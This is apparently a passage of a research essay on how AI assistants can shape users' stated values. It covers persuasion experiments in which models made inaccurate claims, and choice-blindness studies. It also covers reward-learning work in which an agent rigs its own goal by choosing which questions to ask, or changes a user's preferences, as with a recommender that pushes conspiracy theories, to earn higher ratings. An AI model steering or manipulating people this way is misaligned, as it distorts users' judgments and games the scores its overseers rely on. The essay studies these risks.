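They also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Having a conversation made a bigger difference, moving people 41% further than a short written message with one model and 52% further with another.

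The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 claims, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining everything that made the models persuasive would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

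The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of claims, accurate or not, predicted persuasiveness much better. Models apparently became less accurate when they were pushed to make more claims.

Newer models have since proved more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. The models, which across the experiments included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position the persuader was assigned, 48% supported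 it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Volume again appears to explain much of the advantage. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants' beliefs about whether their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05).

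In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. This shows that AI can change what people do, but not that it changes what they value. People can give more because they have learned that a small sum buys a vaccine.

Most of the effect on opinions eventually disappeared. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any difference between the effects of the AI and the fundraisers.

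In their work on choice blindness, Strandberg and colleagues found a shift of 12 to 13 points after a few minutes across all altered ratings, including those people corrected. A false record with no outside argument therefore moved young Swedes roughly as far as a quarter of an hour with a persuasive AI moved British adults. The issues and samples differ too much to rank the two influences, but Ruth's assistant could have a large effect without arguing with her.

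It is less clear how well the persuasion results apply to Ruth. In the 2025 study, the two strategies closest to a conversation about values were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral concerns, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal experience. Both persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Perhaps people's values are harder to influence than their factual beliefs, or perhaps policy questions have more facts to cite. Fewer checkable facts bear on whether Ruth should disown her delays, although an assistant with her calendar could still cite many.

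### Accepting a paragraph the AI wrote

Writing assistants combine the two influences, because they attribute a view to the writer and supply the wording and often the reasons. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political propositions each. An AI model turned each participant's rating, bullet points or paragraph into a new paragraph, which the participant then had to edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the text only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small.

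This figure is ambiguous on its own, because an accurate paragraph needs no editing. However, a model given only someone's choice of 70 on a scale has to invent the reasons, and people rarely edited the paragraphs whatever information they had given the model. The participants also said that they were fairly confident in their opinions and thought the issues moderately important, so indifference doesn't obviously explain the lack of editing. They may have accepted unfamiliar reasons because they agreed with the paragraph's conclusion.

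*Reactive Writers (2026)* describes how this might happen. It analyzes logs from 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant that suggests text as people write. Writers stopped searching their memories for ideas and began to evaluate and develop the ones the assistant offered. Ruth, for example, would decide whether "I find last-minute work stressful" sounds right instead of asking herself what bothers her about a late start. The sentence may be true, but she is now less likely to think of other things she would have remembered.

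*Reactive Writers* also cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants changed both the opinions people expressed and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Most of this work concerns opinions on public questions, but one finding is closer to Ruth's case: suggestions can lead people to write about themselves from a different perspective. Describing herself differently doesn't by itself change what a person endorses, but someone who has just called herself disorganized may well judge her habits accordingly.

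### Users who ask for the verdict

Experiments have not settled whether people hand their value judgments to AI systems in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic. The researchers call a value judgment distorted when it is not authentic to the person's own values, meaning deep principles that guide the person across many situations. Their example is someone who cares about a forest but is pressured by an AI, without noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first.

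A transcript rarely reveals what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion instead. They defined it as the user delegating moral judgments, or the understanding of their own values, to the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale:

- None: the AI helps users to clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
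- Mild: users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep the final say.
- Moderate: users regularly treat it as the judge of right and wrong.
- Severe: users systematically hand over their moral judgment.

In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's.

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 7,883 conversations that the model had rated moderate or severe. Users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong?", and seldom resisted it. Most often they wanted a judgment of someone else, but many asked whether they themselves had behaved well. Users also approved of these conversations more than average, which matters if developers train the AI on approval.

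The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted. They caution that this is weak evidence of safety, because they could detect a distortion only if the user recognized and regretted it in the same conversation.

The example of Ruth's assistant shows two further limits. First, the definition compares a judgment with values the person already has, so if Ruth has never taken a view on her delays, it gives no standard for calling her new view distorted. Second, an assistant that asks about her values, listens and offers a tidy summary would probably get the best rating on the scale, because it helps her clarify her values and passes no judgment. The study counts people who ask the AI what to think, so it would miss an AI that gives people a slightly wrong account of what they already think.

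### A summary that asks for confirmation

Many designs for eliciting values would include such a summary, because a long conversation is hard to act on and it seems fair to let the person check the result. The closest experiment took place during a Swedish election. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, surveyed voters on issues that divided the two main coalitions and secretly altered their replies to place them in the opposite camp. They invited the voters to explain the altered replies, combined the replies into an overall score, and asked the voters again how they intended to vote. The voters detected at most 22% of the altered replies.

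Rieznik and colleagues report that voting intentions changed in Sweden but not in their own Argentine experiment. A false summary can therefore go unnoticed without affecting the larger decision it is supposed to inform. The assistant, however, would act directly on the summary. Once Ruth has confirmed that her delays are a mistake, it will start her on large jobs early, whether or not she has changed her mind about anything else.

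Her confirmation would make a summary more reliable, but not as close to certain as "the user confirmed this" suggests. Suppose the assistant summarizes 100 of her views and gets 10 of them backwards. If she confirms every correct summary and catches half of the wrong ones, as people did in the Lund experiments on principles and policies, she will confirm 95 summaries, five of them wrong. Her check cuts the error rate from 10% to about 5%.

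The assistant might check again a week later. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, when people had accepted a false rating, their answers a week later were still on the wrong side of the midpoint 41% to 47% of the time. At that rate, about two of Ruth's five errors would reappear and seem independently confirmed, even though the first check had helped produce those answers.

These figures could overstate the problem for a real assistant, because the experimenters deliberately reversed people's answers, and a summary written in good faith should seldom be so far off. But smaller errors are probably harder to spot. "You want to stop delaying" is close to what Ruth said about some months being bad, and she could confirm it without much thought. She also might never have had a firm answer for the summary to contradict, whereas the Lund participants had marked theirs on a scale a few minutes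 earlier.

Explanations then make the summary harder to reject. If the assistant asks Ruth why she dislikes her delays, she will find reasons, and the dread she mentions will be real. If the assistant lists reasons itself, it can produce more in a minute than she could in an hour. It might mention four bad nights in May, two late invoices and some research on deadlines. All of this could be accurate, but it would all support the summary, because the assistant set out to explain the summary and nobody asked it to list the jobs that went well after a late start.

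### Persuasion and learning

The objection raised about question order, that a changed answer may reflect learning, also applies to explanations. If the assistant shows Ruth that clients returned nine of her last ten rushed translations with corrections, and she decides that her delays are a mistake, she has learned something. The assistant has still steered her, but she might be grateful for it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces.

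The objection is weakest when the assistant has misreported Ruth's answer. She has then received false evidence about her own opinion and learned nothing about her delays. Even if she reasons sensibly from that evidence, as Strandberg and colleagues think their participants did, her conclusion is based on a mistake. Showing her what she originally said would help test whether her new view depends on the false report. If she returns to her earlier view, it did. If she keeps the new view because explaining it reminded her of something important, she may have learned something after all. The two Lund teams finished their measurements before they revealed the trick, so we can't tell from their results how many people would have gone back to their earlier views or kept the new ones for this reason.

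When the assistant supplies the reasons, an elicitor can check whether they are true. People cannot be relied on to do this themselves. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and people felt they had learned just as much from the inaccurate ones. Someone who changes her view because of a false claim may be reasoning well, but her endorsement should weaken when she learns the claim is false. An elicitor could test this by retracting the false claims and asking her again.

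An accurate explanation can still mislead by presenting true claims for only one side. Suppose the assistant had argued, just as fluently and truthfully, that Ruth's delays do her no harm. If that would have moved her equally far in the other direction, her endorsement depends on which side the assistant took. If the stronger case moves people further regardless of who hears it first, they are responding at least partly to its merits. Ruth can't hear both arguments with a fresh mind, but researchers could assign similar people to each. The persuasion experiments were not designed to compare arguments for a position with arguments for its opposite. The 2012 questionnaire reversed people's answers in both directions, and participants argued for whichever side they believed they had taken.

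How long a change of view lasts is a poor guide to whether it was justified. Strandberg and colleagues' participants were still some distance from their original views after a week, though they had no evidence about the policies beyond what they had told themselves. People also forget good arguments, so the small effect that remained several months after talking to an AI doesn't show that what they heard was wrong.

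An assistant can influence higher-order judgments without making any checkable claim, which is also true of policy opinions but to a lesser degree. Whether Ruth's delays spoil her translations or make her lose sleep are questions of fact, but how much the lost sleep should count against a free afternoon depends on what she cares about. An assistant could change that judgment by remarking that professionals plan ahead. She would have learned nothing new, and the assistant would have no false claim to withdraw. Whether such influence is ever legitimate is a philosophical question that fact-checking can't settle.

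The assistant could ask Ruth what changed her mind. It would seem to be learning if she names the nine returned translations, but not if she can only repeat the remark about professionals. But the people in the park also gave clear and sensible reasons, and about half of them did so for the opposite of a view they had marked a few minutes before.

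## What repeated reflection does to a person's values

Instead of acting on Ruth's first answer, the assistant could return to the subject every few weeks, begin with the manual one time and the contract the next, argue both sides, and point out where her answers clash. The hope is that no single question would then matter much, because Ruth would have had many chances to take back an answer that came from how a question was worded.

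Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, assume that the choices people make after reconsidering are closer than their first choices to what they would want if they deliberated fully and made no errors of reasoning. They admit that this could be false, since someone who gets partway to ideal conditions may not get closer to the ideal answer.

Repeated reflection can correct people's values only if they can spot their mistakes when they think again, and if thinking again does not itself shift their views in a new direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's respondents still showed order effects after half a minute of extra thought, but other experiments have tested reflection under more favorable conditions.

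### Attitudes that move because people think about them

In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that an attitude can grow stronger without any new information. In one experiment, people heard a recording of a likeable or an unlikeable person whom they took to be their partner in the study. Some then had time to think about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more, and the unlikeable partner less, than those who were distracted. Tesser proposed that people mostly produce thoughts that fit the attitude they already have. If so, Ruth's mild dislike of her delays could become strong after an hour alone with it, and reflection would have increased the effect of the question that prompted the dislike.

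In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Students who simply rated the jams agreed with the experts fairly well (an average correlation of 0.55). Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with them (0.11).

A 1993 experiment by Wilson's group is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste than the jam study, because it used the participants' own satisfaction as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analyzed their reasons were less happy with it a few weeks later than those who had not. Wilson's explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others, and people adjust their attitude to fit the reasons they manage to state. For example, a person can easily mention lost sleep but may struggle to say what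 they get from an idle afternoon. These were small experiments on minor preferences, so they show that analyzing reasons can mislead people, but not how often it does so on matters they care about.

Writing down reasons can also help. Benjamin and colleagues review two papers that used choices like the disaster problem, where people choose differently depending on whether the options are worded as lives saved or lives lost. In one experiment the difference disappeared when people wrote down their reasons, and in three others it shrank but remained. They also note that justifying one's reasoning tends to improve performance on classroom mathematics but can worsen decisions that depend on feeling. They conclude that it is unclear when choices made this way deserve more trust. Writing down her reasons might help Ruth with the part of her question about whether late starts really harm her work,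 but hurt with the part about her dread.

### Letting people revise choices that conflict

Benjamin and colleagues' own method gives people something more definite to reflect on, namely two of their own answers that don't fit together. They recruited 596 students at Cornell University, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later. The procedure went as follows:

1. Students made 37 hypothetical choices between retirement investments. Many of these were the same choice in a different form. One screen might show a gamble in two stages, for example, and another might show only the overall odds.
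2. The computer put two conflicting choices on one screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices.
3. Students who thought the choices should match picked the one that better represented their preference. They could also change their minds and keep both choices, or reverse both.
4. The computer looked for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It invited students to rank the options, and they could refuse.
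5. The computer went through the remaining conflicts and circles once more. Returning students then did everything again on their second visit.

The students who came back revised 46.0% of the conflicts so that the two choices matched, and revised 72.9% of the circular preferences. Conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start to 8.4% by the end of the second visit, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

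Students did not accept every principle they considered. Under one principle, a choice between two investments should not depend on whether the person has just turned down a safe alternative. Students broke this principle 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end, although their choices shifted on the other principles. This suggests that they were judging the principles and not simply making their answers consistent.

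The students' revisions leaned towards riskier investments, though what they wanted may not have changed. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a person's attitude to risk from random error. In the model, average risk aversion showed no systematic change, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. This suggests that the students had been fairly tolerant of risk all along and had made some cautious choices by mistake. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on the model being right.

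Students may have revised their choices to please the experimenters. To check, the computer also showed them pairs of choices that already matched, with the same question underneath. They changed only 1.9% of these. When the computer asked for their reasons, students cited choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted for about 1% of revisions and about 3% of refusals to revise.

The matching pairs show that students did not change answers merely because someone asked about them. They are weaker evidence about whether students wanted to look consistent, because a student who did would revise the conflicting pairs and leave the matching pairs alone, as most students who revised anything did. The fact that students kept breaking one principle is better evidence against this explanation.

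The students' reasons for revising their choices are more troubling for anyone trying to elicit their preferences. They attributed 45.7% of revisions to a mistake in the original choice. For another 38.4%, they picked the statement "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that deliberation helped students understand their preferences better. But if the students meant it literally, the questions created some of the preferences that the experimenters recorded.

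### Asking people to endorse the rule first

Unlike the Cornell students, participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) first said which principles they accepted. This makes the experiment the closest of all to asking Ruth how she wants to decide. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages.

In the first stage, participants considered general rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied on their behalf or to choose for themselves, knowing that real money could depend on the decision. In the second stage, they chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to lead people to break the rules. In the third, they saw each rule they had selected beside the choices that broke it. They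 could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and these options were presented neutrally.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed participants the opposite of each rule, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants selected the six standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 11% of the time, so they weren't accepting whatever they were shown. People who selected a standard rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

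Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, testing only the independence rule and its opposite. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, then learns that a coin toss may replace whichever they pick with lottery C. Under the independence rule they should still pick A, because C is equally likely either way. The table shows the percentage of conflicts that people resolved in each way. In the remaining cases, they changed both the rule and the choices, or made changes that left a conflict.

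| Rule that people had selected and then broken | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, six standard rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Laboratory, six opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Online, independence rule | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Online, opposite of independence | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results favor reflection. People left about a third of the conflicts between their rules and their choices as they were. When they did resolve one, they usually changed their choices to fit a sensible rule but dropped a silly one. Online, however, people who had signed up to the opposite of independence brought their choices into line with it as often as people who had signed up to independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention, and independence was also among the rules with the weakest laboratory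 results. But an assistant's users will often be tired or busy too. If they endorse a bad principle by accident, showing them that their habits conflict with it may lead them to "correct" good habits.

The online participants also took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence rule 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the rule 30% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't draw firm conclusions from this correlation, but it weakens the assumption that careful thinkers will side with their principles.

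Both experiments involve some outside influence. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes Nielsen and Rehbeck's method and the main alternative to it as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Both experiments also deal with conflicts that resemble arithmetic errors. Someone who ranks three investments in a circle can see that something has gone wrong. But Ruth can dread late starts and enjoy the free afternoons they give her without contradicting herself, so a computer searching her answers for contradictions might find nothing to show her.

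### Two end points from the same beliefs

In these experiments, people resolved their conflicts one at a time. A person who resolved all of them would reach what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. To get there, people compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases. When a principle and a judgment clash, they give up whichever seems less secure, and they continue until nothing clashes.

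Suppose Ruth starts with four beliefs:

- The dread principle: a habit that makes me dread my work is a mistake.
- The no-harm principle: a habit that does my clients no harm is not a mistake.
- My late starts are not a mistake.
- Answering email at midnight is a mistake.

Both of Ruth's habits make her dread her work, and neither harms her clients, so both are wrong under the dread principle and acceptable under the no-harm principle. Each principle fits one of her judgments about the habits and conflicts with the other. When two beliefs conflict, Ruth keeps the one that more of her other beliefs support. If they have equal support, she keeps the judgment about the particular case.

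The assistant first points out that the dread principle condemns her late starts. Her judgment about email supports that principle, and the no-harm principle supports her judgment that late starts are fine. The two have equal support, so she keeps the judgment about late starts and gives up the dread principle. Next, the assistant points out that her midnight email harms no client. Her judgment about late starts still supports the no-harm principle, but her judgment about email lost its only support when she gave up the dread principle. She gives up the judgment about email too, and decides that both habits are fine.

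If the assistant raises the email first instead, the no-harm principle clashes with her judgment about email, and again the two have equal support. She keeps the judgment and gives up the principle. When the assistant then turns to her late starts, the dread principle has support and her judgment that they are fine has none, so she decides that both habits are mistakes.

Ruth applied the same rule to the same beliefs each time and made no error. Further reflection would confirm whichever view the first question led her to. For example, if she has concluded that both habits are fine and then reconsiders the dread principle, she will find that both judgments now count against it.

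The order does not always matter. Suppose Ruth also thinks that leaving her tax return until the last night is a mistake, even though that harms no client either. Two judgments then support the dread principle, and she accepts it whichever conflict comes first. Order decides the outcome in this example only when her beliefs are evenly balanced. But Ruth's assistant asks about her delays because her habits don't settle the matter, so her beliefs may be balanced fairly often when it asks.

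The outcome also depends on how Ruth settles ties. If she kept the principle instead of the judgment, each order of questions would lead to the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises a general form of this problem when discussing the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. Reflective equilibrium is one way to specify that version, but someone has to decide how much weight to give to simple principles and how much to intuitions about cases. In physics, one could choose the weighting that has led to true theories. But if the process itself determines what is valuable for Ruth, there is no separate truth about her values to check the weighting against.

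Carlsmith considers letting people's own attitudes decide how they should reflect. Those attitudes may not settle the question, because people can be as divided about how to reflect as about anything else. Their preferred method might vary with the weather or what they had for breakfast. He also doubts that a person's judgments about how to reflect should automatically overrule their other attitudes, since those judgments are also attitudes of the same person.

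### Drift and agreement between separate paths

Stuart Armstrong has raised a related concern that, during long reflection, a person's values might drift from one step to the next and stop only because they happened to reach a point where further reflection doesn't change them. The person would then be confident in values that might have little to do with their original ones.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Ruth begins 50% confident that her delays are a mistake. Each conversation with the assistant raises or lowers her confidence by ten percentage points, with equal probability, and she stops reconsidering when she reaches 0% or 100%. She is practically certain to settle eventually, and equally likely to settle on either view. She would then have a firm opinion and a long history of reflection behind it, even though chance determined which opinion she reached.

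Now suppose the assistant's way of talking slightly favors the view that delays are a mistake, so each conversation has a 55% chance of raising her confidence in that view. She ends up condemning her delays about 73% of the time. If each conversation moves her by only five points, so she needs more of them to reach a conclusion, the figure rises to about 88%. More reflection can cancel out influences that vary at random from one conversation to the next, but a small influence that always pushes in the same direction adds up. Real people do not change their minds in equal steps, and some influences may fade, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect.

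Carlsmith worries that, even without chance, two versions of the same person might learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with very different values. Reflection also has no obvious stopping point. If someone proposes to trust what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

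He also considers the natural reply that the paths may converge. If Ruth could reflect many times from the same starting point, with different questions in a different order, and reached the same view each time, drift would be a poor explanation. In the model without a bias, ten separate paths would all end in the same place only about once in 500 attempts. Such agreement would suggest that something in her original outlook, or in the facts about her work, was leading her to that view.

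The paths would have to differ in more than their order, however. In the model with a bias and small steps, nearly nine paths in ten agree because of the assistant's slant. A shared method can also make paths agree. In the example with four beliefs, Ruth began by distinguishing her late starts from her midnight email, but both orders led her to treat them alike because she had to make her beliefs consistent each time. Carlsmith sees some merit in giving consistency this much authority, but he asks why it should eliminate a person's other values instead of counting as one value among them.

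Nobody can observe the same person reflecting along many separate paths, but Benjamin and colleagues have a little evidence from the 237 students who went through their procedure twice. The students' initial choices matched across the two visits 68.1% of the time, and their revised choices matched 72.2% of the time. Among those who happened to face the same sums of money on both visits, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. The overall increase is too large to put down to chance, so the students were not just removing conflicts in an arbitrary direction.

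Reconsidering reduced the conflicts among a student's answers by almost two-thirds, but it increased the agreement between the same student's answers a few weeks apart by much less. Both visits used the same procedure, so if it influenced answers in the same way each time, that would have added to the agreement.

Different paths of reflection may lead to some of the same conclusions even if they don't fully converge. Carlsmith expects that few of his possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and he thinks this is enough to call some choices mistakes. Similarly, Ruth might come to accept her late starts on half of the paths and object to them on the other half, but on every path reject a calendar that fills all her free afternoons with work. The assistant could then leave her afternoons alone without deciding which paths led to her real view of the late starts.

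## When the questioner gains from the answer

The pollsters who asked about communist reporters had no stake in the answer, and the order of their questions still changed it. Ruth's assistant may have one. Suppose its developers score it on how well her calendar matches the habits she endorses. It will then score better if she says her long hours are the mistake, because it can simply close her calendar at six every day. If she says the mistake is her delays, it has to get her to start a job she dreads, and it will often fail.

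Her answer could then shift for different reasons. An assistant with no score at stake may shift it by accident, in either direction. An assistant trained on its scores may favor questions about late nights because high scores tended to follow them, without predicting what Ruth will say. An assistant that plans may predict her reply to every question it could ask and choose accordingly. Ruth would not notice the difference, because in each case she hears a reasonable question about an evening she remembers. Shuffling the questions would not stop an assistant from shifting her answer if it can also choose the wording, the examples and when to ask.

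### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that are still learning what their goal is while they act on it. In its example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and treats that answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

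Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say. The paper distinguishes these cases:

- A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts that the agent's actions cannot change. The agent's questions reveal those facts and do nothing else.
- A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift its expected result by choosing different actions, although a choice may change the result on a particular occasion.
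- A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift the expected result.

In the paper's notation, *h* is the full record of what the agent did and observed, μ is the environment, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that record. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, so that

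P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

The record then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The process is unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same for every policy it could follow, from any point onwards.

The table applies these definitions to the child, who may hold any of three beliefs about the parents. It also shows the average reward from asking each parent.

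| What the child believes | Ask mother | Ask father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favor, and either of them can reveal it. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child gains nothing on average by preferring one parent, but no prior fact settles the career. For example, if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the mother's answer makes banking the right career with certainty, and the father's answer does the same for medicine. The rule η would have to assign both careers to this case, which no rule can do. In the last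 row, the child knows both answers in advance and chooses a career by choosing a parent.

Ruth could be in the same position as the parents. The assistant can ask her about a night in April when she was still translating at eleven, or about the medical manual she started four days late. It knows from earlier conversations that she will call her long hours the mistake if it asks about April, and her delays the mistake if it asks about the manual. Shorter hours are worth 10 to the assistant and earlier starts are worth 1, so it asks about April. The question is fair and Ruth answers honestly, but the assistant learns nothing from her answer because its choice of question determined which habit she would call the mistake.

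If Ruth had a settled view, she would give the same answer to either question, and the assistant could only discover what it was. If she had no settled view and the assistant could not predict her replies, it would gain nothing by choosing one question over the other. Its choice would still steer her, because half the time the other question would have led her to the opposite answer. The pollsters were roughly in this position.

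### Why a fair average is not enough

A process can be unriggable and still let the agent reverse its result. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions, but not the sides. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50% chance that its reward will depend on a white win, so the swap does not change the expected result. The agent should still swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

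Ruth's assistant could do something similar if it had to word a question in January and send it to her every month to set that month's goal. In busy months she works late and has no time to put anything off. In quiet months she delays but finishes by six. With a plain wording, she names whichever habit is troubling her that month. A leading wording gets her to name the other one, so she condemns delays in busy months and late nights in quiet ones. If busy and quiet months are equally common, she gives each answer half the time under either wording, but the leading wording lets the assistant earn full marks every month for correcting a habit she doesn't have at the time.

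Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected result as some uninfluenceable one. Processes with the same expected result give the agent the same best policy, so some uninfluenceable process would also lead the chess player to lose on purpose. In the career example, the matching process has to use strange goals that no parent would recommend, such as one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. So it matters which facts a process learns from, as well as whether the agent can change them.

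### Paying for the convenient answer

Now suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. A child who expects her to say "banker" and the father to say "doctor" will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet the banker reward function gives 10 for asking the father and 9 for asking the mother, and the doctor reward function gives 1 and 0. The child has therefore chosen the action that scores lower under both reward functions it might adopt.

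Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions makes the optimal agent accept one. In Ruth's case, the assistant might question her about late nights for an hour on an afternoon when she has a deadline. The hour makes her start and finish later, so it harms her whichever habit is the mistake, but the assistant gains more from the answer than it loses from the hour.

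Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a small grid, with money one square above the starting point and a stethoscope one square below. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that had asked nobody treated the two careers as equally likely. The researchers compared these agents with repaired ones that followed the answer the mother would have given if asked.

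When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent walked to her and asked before it collected the money. It scored 9.5, while the repaired agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary agent learned nothing new from the answer, but its goal changed only if it asked.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither. Until it asked, half of its goal was still to be a banker, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the doctor standard, when it could have scored 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope. Similarly, if Ruth would condemn her delays however the assistant put the question, the assistant might do best by never asking. It could close her calendar at six and carry on, and checking its questions for bias would not reveal the problem because it would not have asked any.

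When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, and by that standard the ordinary agent earned an average of 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent that made the longer trip to ask her. An assistant might likewise prefer a question because it is quick to ask, even if it has no stake in the answer.

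These agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that needs no model of the parents and no plan to deceive them. The same incentive can therefore shape an assistant through training alone. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for Ruth, who would presumably want to be able to change her mind. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers would have to decide in advance what counts as asking her and which answers count.

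### When the person's own standards change

Even when an uninfluenceable process keeps the assistant's actions from affecting its goal, the assistant can still influence Ruth. Suppose developers fix the goal in advance as the number of days she rates as good. The assistant can't change this goal, but it can raise the number by persuading her to expect less of her days.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, and adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same event may therefore get a different score after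 the person changes. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives the system −100 for showing him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives the system +100 for each one it shows him. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The natural Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the Bob who believes them would want it always to show him more.

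Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, with each step rated by Bob as he is at the time. If doing nothing scores zero, then showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps scores

−100 + 100 × (H − 1).

That comes to −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that plans over two steps gains nothing by converting Bob, but one that plans over three or more should convert him immediately. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that count clicks as they happen have roughly this objective. An assistant that earns daily ratings from Ruth would have it too. She might rate it poorly on the day it tells her that good translators work best under pressure, and well on all the easier days that follow.

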